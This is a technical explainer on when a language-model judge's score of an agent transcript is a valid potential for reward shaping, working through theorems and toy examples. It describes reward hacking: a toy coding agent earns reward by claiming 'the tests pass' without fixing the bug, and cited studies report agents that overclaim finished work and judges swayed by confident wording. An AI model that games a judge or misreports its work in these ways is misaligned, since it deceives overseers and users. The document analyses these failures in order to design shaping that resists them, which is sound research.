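# When a language model's score of an agent transcript is a valid potential for reward shaping

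## What is a potential, and what does a judge of transcripts see?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model that edits code, to act in ways that earn more reward. In many tasks the reward comes late. A coding agent may take fifty steps and be rewarded only at the end, if the bug is fixed. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, so that the agent can learn before its first success. These rewards can come from a hand-written formula or from a language model that reads a record of the agent's work and scores its progress.

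An agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle gets a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever and gain 1 per round trip. Klassen also quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who had the same problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

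A potential removes this kind of loophole. The trainer assigns a number to each state, then adds any rise in that number to the agent's reward and subtracts any fall. The bicycle's step back now subtracts the extra 3 that its step forward added, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

### Decision processes and their values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states, as *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains. The true state, written s,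 is therefore everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone sees it.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Discounting favours reaching a reward sooner. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

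A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. When that policy is optimal, the value is Q\*(s, a), and the best action in a state is the one with the highest Q\*. Because this choice depends only on how the actions in a state compare, lowering all their values by the same amount would not change it.

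### The theorem of 1999

The central result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. On each move from s to s′, add to the task's own reward the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. This property is called policy invariance.

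The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal action value, which equates Q\*(s, a) with the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q\*(s, a). So shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If two actions have values 0.8 and 0.5 in a state with potential 0.3, shaping changes the values to 0.5 and 0.2. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

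For this result to hold, Φ must be bounded if γ is below 1 and episodes can run forever. If γ equals 1, every episode must be certain to end, and the potential of the end state must be zero.

The argument does not require Φ to be a good estimate of progress. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, rely on this when they use a language model's progress scores as potentials, and they checked it on a toy problem with three states and a top reward of 1. They tried four potentials, including a hostile one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. The hostile potential lowered the value of the best policy from 0.90 to −5.05, but the best policy was the same in all four cases. A bad potential can still slow learning, and a good one can speed it up a great deal. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the optimal value of every state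 becomes zero and very little is left to learn over long horizons. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed for a common family of algorithms that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of Q are higher by Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes something further about the environment. A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, for instance when it is tiny and the best action is much better than the alternatives.

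The 1999 result covers a trainer who knows nothing about how states follow one another. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that the potential form is still the only safe one for a trainer with certain kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

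### How the rewards cancel

The theorem has a second explanation, which is the more useful one for judging a practical scoring scheme. Consider an episode of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₁) occurs twice, with a plus sign as the end of the first step and a minus sign as the start of the second, both times multiplied by γ. The same goes for Φ(s₂) with γ². Here are two routes with γ = 0.9 that begin in the same state and finish in a state with potential zero:

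| | Φ(s₀) | Φ(s₁) | Φ(s₂) | Φ(s₃) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.15 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Second route | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.71 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

The first route gives the agent positive shaping rewards early and the second gives them late, but the total on both routes is −0.20, which is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence that amount because it does not choose where it starts. The other remaining term, γ³Φ(s₃), is zero here because the final potential is zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires a final potential of zero for tasks with finite episodes, which affects what a trainer does with a judge's last score.

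The cancellation works only if the number the trainer adds at the end of one step is the same number it subtracts at the start of the next. The number does not have to be accurate.

### What the agent and the judge can read

So far the potential has been a function of the true state, but often nobody can observe that state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and whole floors resemble one another. They model its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process plus an observation function. After each action, the agent receives an observation o instead of the state, and the probability of o depends on the action and the resulting state. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could have come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

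The transcript (or history) h is the sequence of observations, actions and messages up to a given step. For a coding agent, it contains the user's request, the commands the agent ran, their output, and whatever the agent wrote about its progress. The true state includes the contents of every file, opened or not, and the condition of any outside service the program depends on.

The belief state b is the probability distribution over true states given the transcript. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end keeps it in place. If it does not see the goal after one move, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After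 a second move with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The observation was the same both times, but the belief changed because the transcript had grown. A correctly computed belief state holds all the information in the transcript about the present state, but it can still leave the agent's actual square uncertain.

From here on, a language-model judge is a language model that reads an observation or a transcript and returns a score. Its input is text rather than the state itself. This makes no difference in the scheme of Hounwanou and colleagues, because they assume a captioner that turns each state into a fixed description, so a score of that description and the current subgoal is a function of the state and the subgoal. Few agents working in a code repository or a customer-service system have such a captioner. Their judge gets all or part of the transcript, which leads to two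 kinds of mismatch.

Many different transcripts can lead to the same true state. Two agents may leave a repository with identical files, one after a tidy sequence of edits and the other after twenty failed attempts and a boastful summary. If the judge scores the two transcripts differently, it assigns different scores to the same state.

One transcript can also fit many true states. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot tell apart two states that have different files but the same transcript.

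Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, produced both mismatches in one experiment. He built a simulated customer-support desk, took correct runs and introduced a single fault into each. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its closing reply was word for word that of the correct run. A judge that read only the request and the reply returned the same verdict, confidence and reasoning for the faulty run as for the correct one in all 151 comparisons where the fault left the reply unchanged. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because Mohammadi kept the replies identical by design. A real agent in the same environment reported the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

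The opposite mismatch appeared in runs where the agent skipped the eligibility check but paid out the right sum, so the refund on record was still correct. The same model, now told to check every step, flagged all of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. Its scores accurately reflected whether the agent had followed the procedure, but they differed between runs that left the same refund on record.

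Judges also respond to wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with the final state of the database in customer-service tasks. Transcripts with confident phrases of completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for "completed", whatever the agent had done. The five judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones. Letting judges inspect the environment helped but did not eliminate their errors in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Judges with tools for inspecting files, databases and applications gained 0.13 on average in F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, and they reached 0.72.

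### A bug, a claim and a score

Suppose a coding agent faces a bug that is either present or fixed, and this is the only part of the true state that matters until the episode ends. The bug is present at the start, and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Effect on the bug | Text it produces | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | fixes a present bug with probability ½; a fixed bug stays fixed | none | 0 |
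| Claim | none | "the tests pass" | 0 |
| Submit | none; the episode ends | none | 1 if the bug is fixed, otherwise 0 |

The judge gives 0.9 if the latest message claims success and 0.3 otherwise.

Claim is crude but plausible. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files well within their reading capacity. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review. Even a truthful report of passing tests may not be enough to determine the state. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported that it was done, but the pull request the user wanted was tracking a different branch.

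Suppose first that the agent could see whether the bug is fixed, and let γ = 0.9. With the bug present, the action values under the best policy are about 0.82 for repair, 0.74 for claim and 0 for submit. With the bug fixed, submit is worth 1, and repair and claim are each worth 0.9. Claim is never the best choice because it only uses up a step.

In the example, however, neither the agent nor the judge sees the bug. The transcript records that a repair took place but not whether it worked.

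| Transcript so far | Probability that the bug is fixed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0.3 |
| repair | ½ | 0.3 |
| repair, repair | ¾ | 0.3 |
| claim | 0 | 0.9 |
| repair, claim | ½ | 0.9 |
| claim, repair | ½ | 0.9 |

The table shows both mismatches. The state "bug present" occurs with a score of 0.3 before any claim and 0.9 after one. The transcript "repair" scores 0.3 whether the bug is present or fixed.

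If a trainer uses these scores as potentials, the first claim earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.51, even though the bug is untouched. A first repair that works earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03. Whether these rewards encourage the agent to make claims and never repair the bug depends on how much shaping reward it loses later in the episode.

Two questions about such a score are easy to confuse. The first is whether adding the shaping rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The second is whether the score is state-determined, meaning the same for all transcripts that end in the same true state. This judge's score is clearly not state-determined, but the first question remains open. Its answer depends on whether a potential can be defined on transcripts instead of states and on how the judge's last score is handled. A state-determined score can also be a poor measure of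 progress. If a judge always gave 0.9 when a bug was present and 0.3 when it was fixed, its score would be state-determined but would rank the two states in the wrong order. The 1999 theorem would still guarantee that the set of optimal policies is unchanged, provided the final potential is zero.

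## Does the potential have to depend only on the true state?

The 1999 theorem defines the potential on states, but the cancellation behind it requires only one number for each point of the episode, which the trainer adds when the agent arrives at that point and subtracts when it leaves. The number can come from the true state, a judge's reading of the transcript, or a random draw.

### The sum for any sequence of numbers

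Take an episode of n steps. Before each action the trainer writes down a number, Φ₀, Φ₁ and so on up to Φₙ₋₁, and at the end of the episode one more number, Φₙ. The shaping reward for step t is γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. The discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + … + γⁿΦₙ) − (Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀.

Everything from γΦ₁ to γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁ occurs in both brackets and disappears. So for any episode at all,

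shaped return = original return + γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀.

This is true of each episode, not just on average. It requires the trainer to use the same γ for the shaping rewards as for the return, but no state appears in the algebra. The same calculation works from the middle of an episode, where shaping adds γⁿ⁻ᵗΦₙ − Φₜ to the return from step t onwards.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies agents that cross a grid while seeing only part of it. It applies the identity to episodes that end in lava and episodes that end at the goal. With a final potential of zero in both cases, only the task's own reward distinguishes them.

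### When the leftover terms do no harm

A policy's expected shaped return is its expected original return plus the expected value of γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀. The ranking of policies does not change if this extra amount is the same for all of them, and two conditions are enough to ensure that.

The first condition is that the final potential Φₙ is zero. A nonzero constant is safe only if γ equals 1 or all episodes have the same length. With γ = 0.9 and a final potential of 1, the leftover is 0.81 after a two-step episode and 0.35 after a ten-step one, so the agent gains by finishing early.

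The second condition is that Φ₀ does not depend on the policy. A fixed judge meets this condition if its only input is the user's request, because the agent has not acted yet. The condition fails if the judge predicts the current agent's chance of success. Suppose γ = 1, one policy succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, and the judge predicts both rates perfectly at the start. Their expected shaped returns are 0.2 − 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.8, so both are zero and no longer show which policy is better.

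When both conditions hold, every policy's expected return falls by the same constant, the average of Φ₀ over the possible starts. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves the result in this form for tasks of fixed length without discounting, and allows the potential to have a different formula at each step. Its experiments set all the potentials to zero, so they don't test the result.

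A constant shift preserves the whole ranking of policies and the size of the gaps between them. The ranking also holds within any class of policies, such as those that remember the whole transcript, those that see only the last message, or those that a particular neural network can represent. A real agent often cannot carry out the best policy overall, but the best policy it can carry out is the same before and after shaping.

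These two conditions concern whole episodes. An agent also compares actions in the middle of an episode, and for that the potential Φₜ must be fixed before the agent chooses action t. With a final potential of zero, shaping then lowers the value of every action at step t by the same Φₜ. If Φₜ depended on the action, shaping could change which action looks best. Suppose two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6, and the trainer assigns a potential of 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. The shaped values are 0.3 and 0.6, so the worse action looks better. When the agent takes the first action, the trainer also adds γ × 0.5 to the previous step's reward, which makes the episode's total correct. But the values compared at step t don't include the previous step's reward, so they reflect only the deduction.

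Harutyunyan and colleagues made this mistake in 2015, when they proposed potentials that depended on the action (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). Seven years later, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the scheme preserves optimality only for the first action of an episode, so later actions may be suboptimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that, to fix this, the agent has to remove the potential's effect from its learned action values.

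For an agent that works from a transcript, the third condition lets the judge read everything before the next action. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of the algorithms that transformers can learn while interacting with an environment, allows the potential to be any bounded function of that history, provided the discounts match and the final potential is zero. A judge's score from 0 to 1 meets the boundedness requirement.

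### From states to histories

It took researchers some time to notice how little the proof assumes, and they gave up the restriction to states in stages.

Trainers often want to improve a potential while the agent is still learning, so the first extension let the potential depend on time as well as state. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the agent's policy can settle before the potential does, contrary to the accepted view. They defined the shaping reward as γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. For any given sequence of states and actions, the shaped return is then the original return minus the first potential.

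Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that carried no useful information. An agent had to learn the shortest route through a maze, which took 41 steps. It lost 1 per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one version, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for a square every time the agent entered it. In the other, it drew the number between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away. They ran each version 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. The shaped agents learned more slowly than the unshaped ones, but they all learned the 41-step route.

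An agent that entered the same square of this maze twice would nearly always get two different potentials. Similarly, a language model can give the same transcript different scores on two readings. This inconsistency does not change the objective, as long as the trainer stores each score and uses the stored number both times it appears in the shaping rewards.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and higher starting estimates does not hold when the potential changes during learning, because no starting estimates can account for changes that are not yet known. They also found that the guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping leaves the equilibria of their game unchanged, but it can affect which equilibrium they reach. In a coordination game for two agents, unshaped pairs learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and pairs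 with random potentials learned it more often. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on the single-agent theorem to keep improving its potential throughout training.

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) made the potential depend on the agent's past actions. They wanted instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left" to help an agent play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They trained a neural network on clips of human play and people's descriptions of those clips to estimate whether a description matched a given mix of actions. During play, the network received the instruction and the fraction of past steps on which the agent had chosen each action. The potential was the estimated probability that the two were related minus the estimated probability that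 they were not.

The network did not take the screen as input, so two agents in the same place, with the same objects around them, could have different potentials because one had mostly moved left and the other had mostly jumped. Over 15 tasks, the language rewards raised the average number of successful episodes in 500,000 steps from 903 to 1,529. They significantly sped up learning in 11 tasks and slowed it in one, where the network interpreted the word "jump" poorly.

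Goyal and colleagues proved invariance by enlarging the state to include a count of each action so far, rather than by using the telescoping sum. The counts don't affect the game, so a policy that was optimal before remains optimal if it ignores them. The potential is a function of the enlarged state, so the 1999 theorem applies. They point out that the enlarged problem can also have additional optimal policies that use the counts.

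Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, let the potential depend on the whole history of visited states. They asked people to name a few places that an agent should pass on its way to a goal, such as the doorways between rooms. Their potential was a constant times the number of these subgoals that the agent had reached in order. If the constant is 10, an agent in the first room has a potential of 0 before it goes through the first doorway and 10 after it has gone through and come back, so the potential can't be a function of the agent's position alone.

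Using the history also solves a practical problem. The obvious potential on states is high at the doorway and zero elsewhere, so the agent loses its bonus as soon as it walks on. In Okudo and Yamada's experiments, this simpler version did not work well, and the agent learned faster with the version that has a memory than with the alternatives. Their companion paper, *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), replaces the constant with a value that the program learns for each number of subgoals reached, and cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as the justification.

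The invariance proof for histories uses the same telescoping sum. After any history h, shaping lowers the value of each action by Φ(h). This amount can differ between histories that end in the same state, but after a given history it is the same for every action.

Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Okudo and Yamada address the potential at the end of an episode in their proofs. For tasks that end, their results need the added condition that the final potential is zero.

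### The general condition

Forbes and colleagues found a condition that covers all these cases and some others. They first published it in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their Theorem 1 puts no restriction on what the potentials depend on. It states that shaping rewards of the form γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ leave the set of optimal policies unchanged if, for every step t from 0 to n − 1,

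E[γⁿ⁻ᵗΦₙ − Φₜ] = Φ′ₜ,

where Φ′ₜ can be anything that does not vary with the action at step t.

| Part of the condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Φₜ | the potential at step t, which the trainer subtracts when the agent acts |
| Φₙ | the final potential |
| γⁿ⁻ᵗ | the discount on the final potential, as seen from step t |
| E | the average over everything that can still happen: the agent's later actions, the environment's responses and any randomness in the rewards |
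| Φ′ₜ | whatever amount remains, which must be the same for all actions at step t |
| for every step t | the condition has to hold at each decision, not only the first |

The left-hand side is the amount that shaping adds to the value of an action at step t. If this amount is the same for every action, the best action stays the best. When the final potential is zero and Φₜ is fixed before the agent acts, the left-hand side is −Φₜ, so the condition holds.

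The condition is also looser than that in two ways. First, it concerns an average, so the final potential may be random. Devlin and Kudenko mention no special potential for the goal of their maze, so in the first version it was presumably a random number between 0 and 50, like all the others. Its mean was 25 whatever the agent did, and there was no discounting, so it could not favour one route over another. Second, Φₙ and Φₜ may each vary with the action if the two variations cancel. Forbes and colleagues use this to convert almost any bonus into a harmless one, for instance by deducting the accumulated bonuses on the last step.

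*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that if a potential depends on the full history and no shorter summary is enough, the result "must be stated over histories". It adds that a guarantee for a process whose state also includes the learner's value estimates or stored experience does not imply a guarantee for the original task.

This worry does not apply to a fixed judge that reads only the current episode. By the identity, shaping with such a judge preserves the ranking of all policies by expected return in the original task, including policies that ignore the history. If a policy that looks only at the current state was the best of all before shaping, it is still the best afterward. Bahrpeyma's caution does apply to a potential that depends on the learner, because Φ₀ can then differ between policies, as it did for the judge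 that predicted the agent's own success rate.

### A judge that fails the definition and keeps the objective

A score is state-determined if there is a function g on true states such that every transcript that can end in true state s has score g(s). A score is not state-determined if two transcripts can end in the same true state but have different scores. If the task has a step limit, the clock is part of the true state, because the number of steps left affects what can happen next. A potential that changes on a fixed schedule can therefore be state-determined in such a task.

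The judge that scores a coding agent's claims doesn't meet this definition, since the same unfixed bug scores 0.3 before a claim and 0.9 after it. The judge still satisfies the three conditions if the trainer sets the final potential to zero. The first score is always 0.3, and each later score depends only on messages the agent has already written. The next table shows what several plans earn with γ = 0.9. The agent cannot see whether a repair has worked, so each plan is a fixed list of actions.

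| Plan | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted shaping sum | Expected task return | Expected shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim, submit | 0.51, −0.90 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| repair, claim, submit | −0.03, 0.51, −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| repair, submit | −0.03, −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| repair twice, submit | −0.03, −0.03, −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| repair three times, submit | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03, −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

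The agent still receives 0.51 for the claim, but it loses that gain when it submits, because the potential drops from 0.9 to zero. With or without shaping, the best plan is to make three repairs and then submit, since a fourth repair would reduce the return more through delay than it would raise it through reliability. An agent that makes claims forever and never submits doesn't gain either. It receives 0.51 for the first claim and loses 0.09 on every later step, which again totals −0.30 after discounting.

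The same thing happens at each decision. At the start, repair is worth 0.64, claim 0.57 and submit 0, assuming the agent follows the best plan afterwards. Shaping lowers all three by 0.3, to 0.34, 0.27 and −0.30. After one claim the bug is still present, so the original values are the same, but shaping now lowers them by 0.9, to −0.26, −0.33 and −0.90. The two transcripts have different deductions for the same true state, but repair ranks first in both, with the same lead over claim. A learner that stores a single value for each state would mix the two deductions, which can disturb its learning but doesn't change which policy earns the most.

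A score that depends only on the state can also change the objective. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) train agents on long computing tasks with known correct intermediate results. After every turn, a program compares the agent's workspace with those results and returns a potential between 0 and 1. This potential depends only on the workspace, not on how the agent reached it. But Hu and colleagues keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, so a run earns a quarter of its final potential, plus 1 if it passes.

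They do this deliberately, because their training method learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails, the pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them, so there are no differences to learn from. With the final potential included, a failed run that got further gets a higher reward. This also gives the agent an incentive to make partial progress for its own sake, which was not part of the original objective.

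So a potential on the true state is sufficient for policy invariance when the final potential is zero, but it is not necessary. This is consistent with the other half of the 1999 theorem, in which Ng and colleagues proved that any other form of added reward can lead to a suboptimal policy. Bahrpeyma specifies that this proof concerns rewards that depend on a single transition, meaning the state before, the action and the state after. Within that class, a trainer who knows nothing about the environment must use a potential on states. A reward based on a judge's reading of the transcript is outside this class, because the same transition can receive different rewards after different histories.

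## What changes when the judge sees only part of the state?

Shaping adds γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ to an episode's return no matter what the judge has read. Missing information therefore cannot change the objective if the final potential is zero, the first score does not depend on the policy, and the trainer fixes each score before the agent's next action. Missing information can still make the shaping rewards less helpful, and it affects whether the score is also a potential over the true state. All four rows below apply when these three conditions hold.

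| What the judge reads | Is the objective preserved? | Is the score a potential over the true state? |
|---|---|---|
| only the latest observation | yes | only if the true state determines everything in the observation that affects the score |
| the whole transcript, from which it forms a belief | yes | rarely, because transcripts that end in the same state can lead to different beliefs |
| less than the agent sees | yes | only if the true state determines everything the judge reads that affects the score |
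| more than the agent sees, such as hidden tests | yes, if the agent cannot read the shaping rewards during an episode | yes, if nothing except the present state affects the score |

### Only the latest observation

Suppose a judge scores one picture or message o at a time, giving Φ(o). In Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four squares, three squares look identical, so the judge gives them the same score. The square determines the picture, so the score depends only on the state and the 1999 theorem applies directly. But the score doesn't help the agent find the goal, because moving between these three squares gives the same shaping reward in either direction. If each scores 0.2 and γ is 0.9, that reward is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02.

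With an unreliable camera, the robot could stand in the same square twice and get two different pictures with two different scores, so the state would no longer determine the score. Nor does the state determine the score when the observation includes the agent's own words, as with the judge that gives 0.9 for "the tests pass". Neither judge changes the objective, for the same reason that Devlin and Kudenko's random potentials did not.

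### A potential on beliefs

Earlier steps often contain information about the present state, so a judge that reads the whole transcript can give better hints. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, worked out an ideal version of this for agents that plan under uncertainty. They define the potential on the belief state b. When an action and the observation that follows change the belief from b to b′, the shaping reward is

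F(b, b′) = γΦ(b′) − Φ(b).

The 1999 theorem covers this case because beliefs have the Markov property. Bayes' theorem gives the next belief from only the present belief, the action and the new observation. The probability of each observation and the expected reward (the average of the rewards in the possible states, weighted by b) also depend only on the present belief and the action. A partially observed problem is therefore equivalent to a Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, as Fischer and Taş (2020) explain in *Information Particle Filter Tree*. The theorem then holds with b in place of s. Eck and colleagues published their proofs in a longer paper, *Potential-based reward shaping for finite horizon online POMDP planning* (2016).

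The simplest belief potential starts from a potential φ on true states and takes its average under the belief:

Φ(b) = the sum over all states s of b(s) × φ(s).

In the coding agent example, let φ be 0 when the bug is present and 1 when it is fixed. After one repair, each of these two states has probability ½, so Φ(b) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. With these values of φ, the potential is the probability that the bug is fixed. The shaping rewards with γ = 0.9 are as follows.

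| Action | Φ(b) before | Φ(b) after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| first repair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| second repair | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.18 |
| third repair | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.04 |
| fourth repair | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.9 × 0.9375 − 0.875 = −0.03 |

The shaping rewards are positive for the three repairs in the best plan and negative for the fourth, which is not part of it. This is because an agent that submits now earns, on average, the probability that the bug is fixed, so the shaping reward for a repair is the expected gain from making that repair and then submitting instead of submitting at once. A claim after the first repair earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 because it uses a step without changing the belief. When the agent submits, it loses all its potential, and the discounted total of the shaping rewards is zero for every plan.

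Even a correct belief is usually not a potential over the true state. If the first repair works, the transcripts "repair" and "repair, repair" both end with the bug fixed, but their scores are 0.5 and 0.75. The scores could be equal only if the transcript showed whether the repair had worked.

A belief potential can also measure certainty instead of progress. Eck and colleagues suggest rewarding certainty, and Fischer and Taş use negative entropy to do so. They reason that an agent with more information can make better decisions, so more certain beliefs tend to be worth more. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one state has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For the robot in the row of squares, rewarding certainty is a sensible hint. Its entropy falls from 1.37 bits after one move to 1.08 bits after two, so with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward for the second move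 is 0.9 × (−1.08) + 1.37 = 0.40.

For the coding agent, the same potential penalizes a useful first repair. The agent starts out certain that the bug is present, so its entropy is zero. The first repair leaves even odds that the bug is still there, which raises the entropy to one bit and gives the repair a shaping reward of −0.9. The best plan is still three repairs and a submission, because the agent gets this amount back by the end of the episode, but a learner would have to discover that plan despite the early penalty.

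### Planning a few steps ahead

Some agents choose each action by planning a fixed number of steps, H, ahead. They add up the rewards along each possible path and take the first action of the path with the highest total. This total leaves out any reward beyond step H, so a planner with a short horizon may take a small reward now and miss a larger one later.

For an agent that plans only H steps ahead, the leftover end term is intentional. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that shaping changes the total for an H-step path by γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential is the same for all paths, and the end term estimates the rewards after the horizon, much like a chess program's evaluation of the position where its search stops. If the planner replaced Φ(s_H) with zero, shaping would have no effect on its choices. On a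 path that reaches the real end of the episode, the final potential should still be zero because no further reward can follow.

The coding agent shows how much the end term can help. Suppose it looks only one step ahead. Without shaping, all three actions look equally worthless at the start. Even if the agent happens to pick repair, it submits on the next step, because submitting is then worth 0.5 and anything else 0. This earns 0.45 on average. Now let it add 0.9 times the belief potential at the end of its one-step look:

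| Repairs so far | Value of submitting | Value of another repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | repair |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | repair |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | repair |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | submit |

The table does not subtract the current potential, which is the same for every action. With the end term, the one-step planner finds the best plan and earns 0.64.

Eck and colleagues tested this idea on RockSample, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a grid of rocks whose quality it doesn't know but can check. The agent gains 10 points for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. With a short horizon and no shaping, it took the certain 10 points for leaving whenever it could. All three potentials they tried raised the agent's original reward at the shortest horizons, and none significantly lowered it at longer ones. The potential that favoured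 becoming certain about the rocks before leaving did best by a wide margin.

A short-sighted planner depends much more on the quality of the potential than an agent that can eventually find the optimal policy does. With negative entropy as the potential, the one-step coding agent would value a first repair at −0.9 and the other two actions at 0, so it would never repair anything. The optimal policy is the same as before, but this planner cannot find it. Sorg and colleagues point out that a potential-based reward may change a limited agent's behavior in this way.

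### A belief over the stages of a task

For a language-model judge, a full belief over every file and service would be too large to be practical. A belief about how far the agent has got is more realistic. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a belief of this kind, though its evidence comes from sensors rather than a language model. The paper describes each task with a reward machine, which is a set of stages and the events that move the agent between them. In one task, an agent must collect coffee and bring it to an office. The stages are "no coffee yet", "coffee collected", "success" and "failure".

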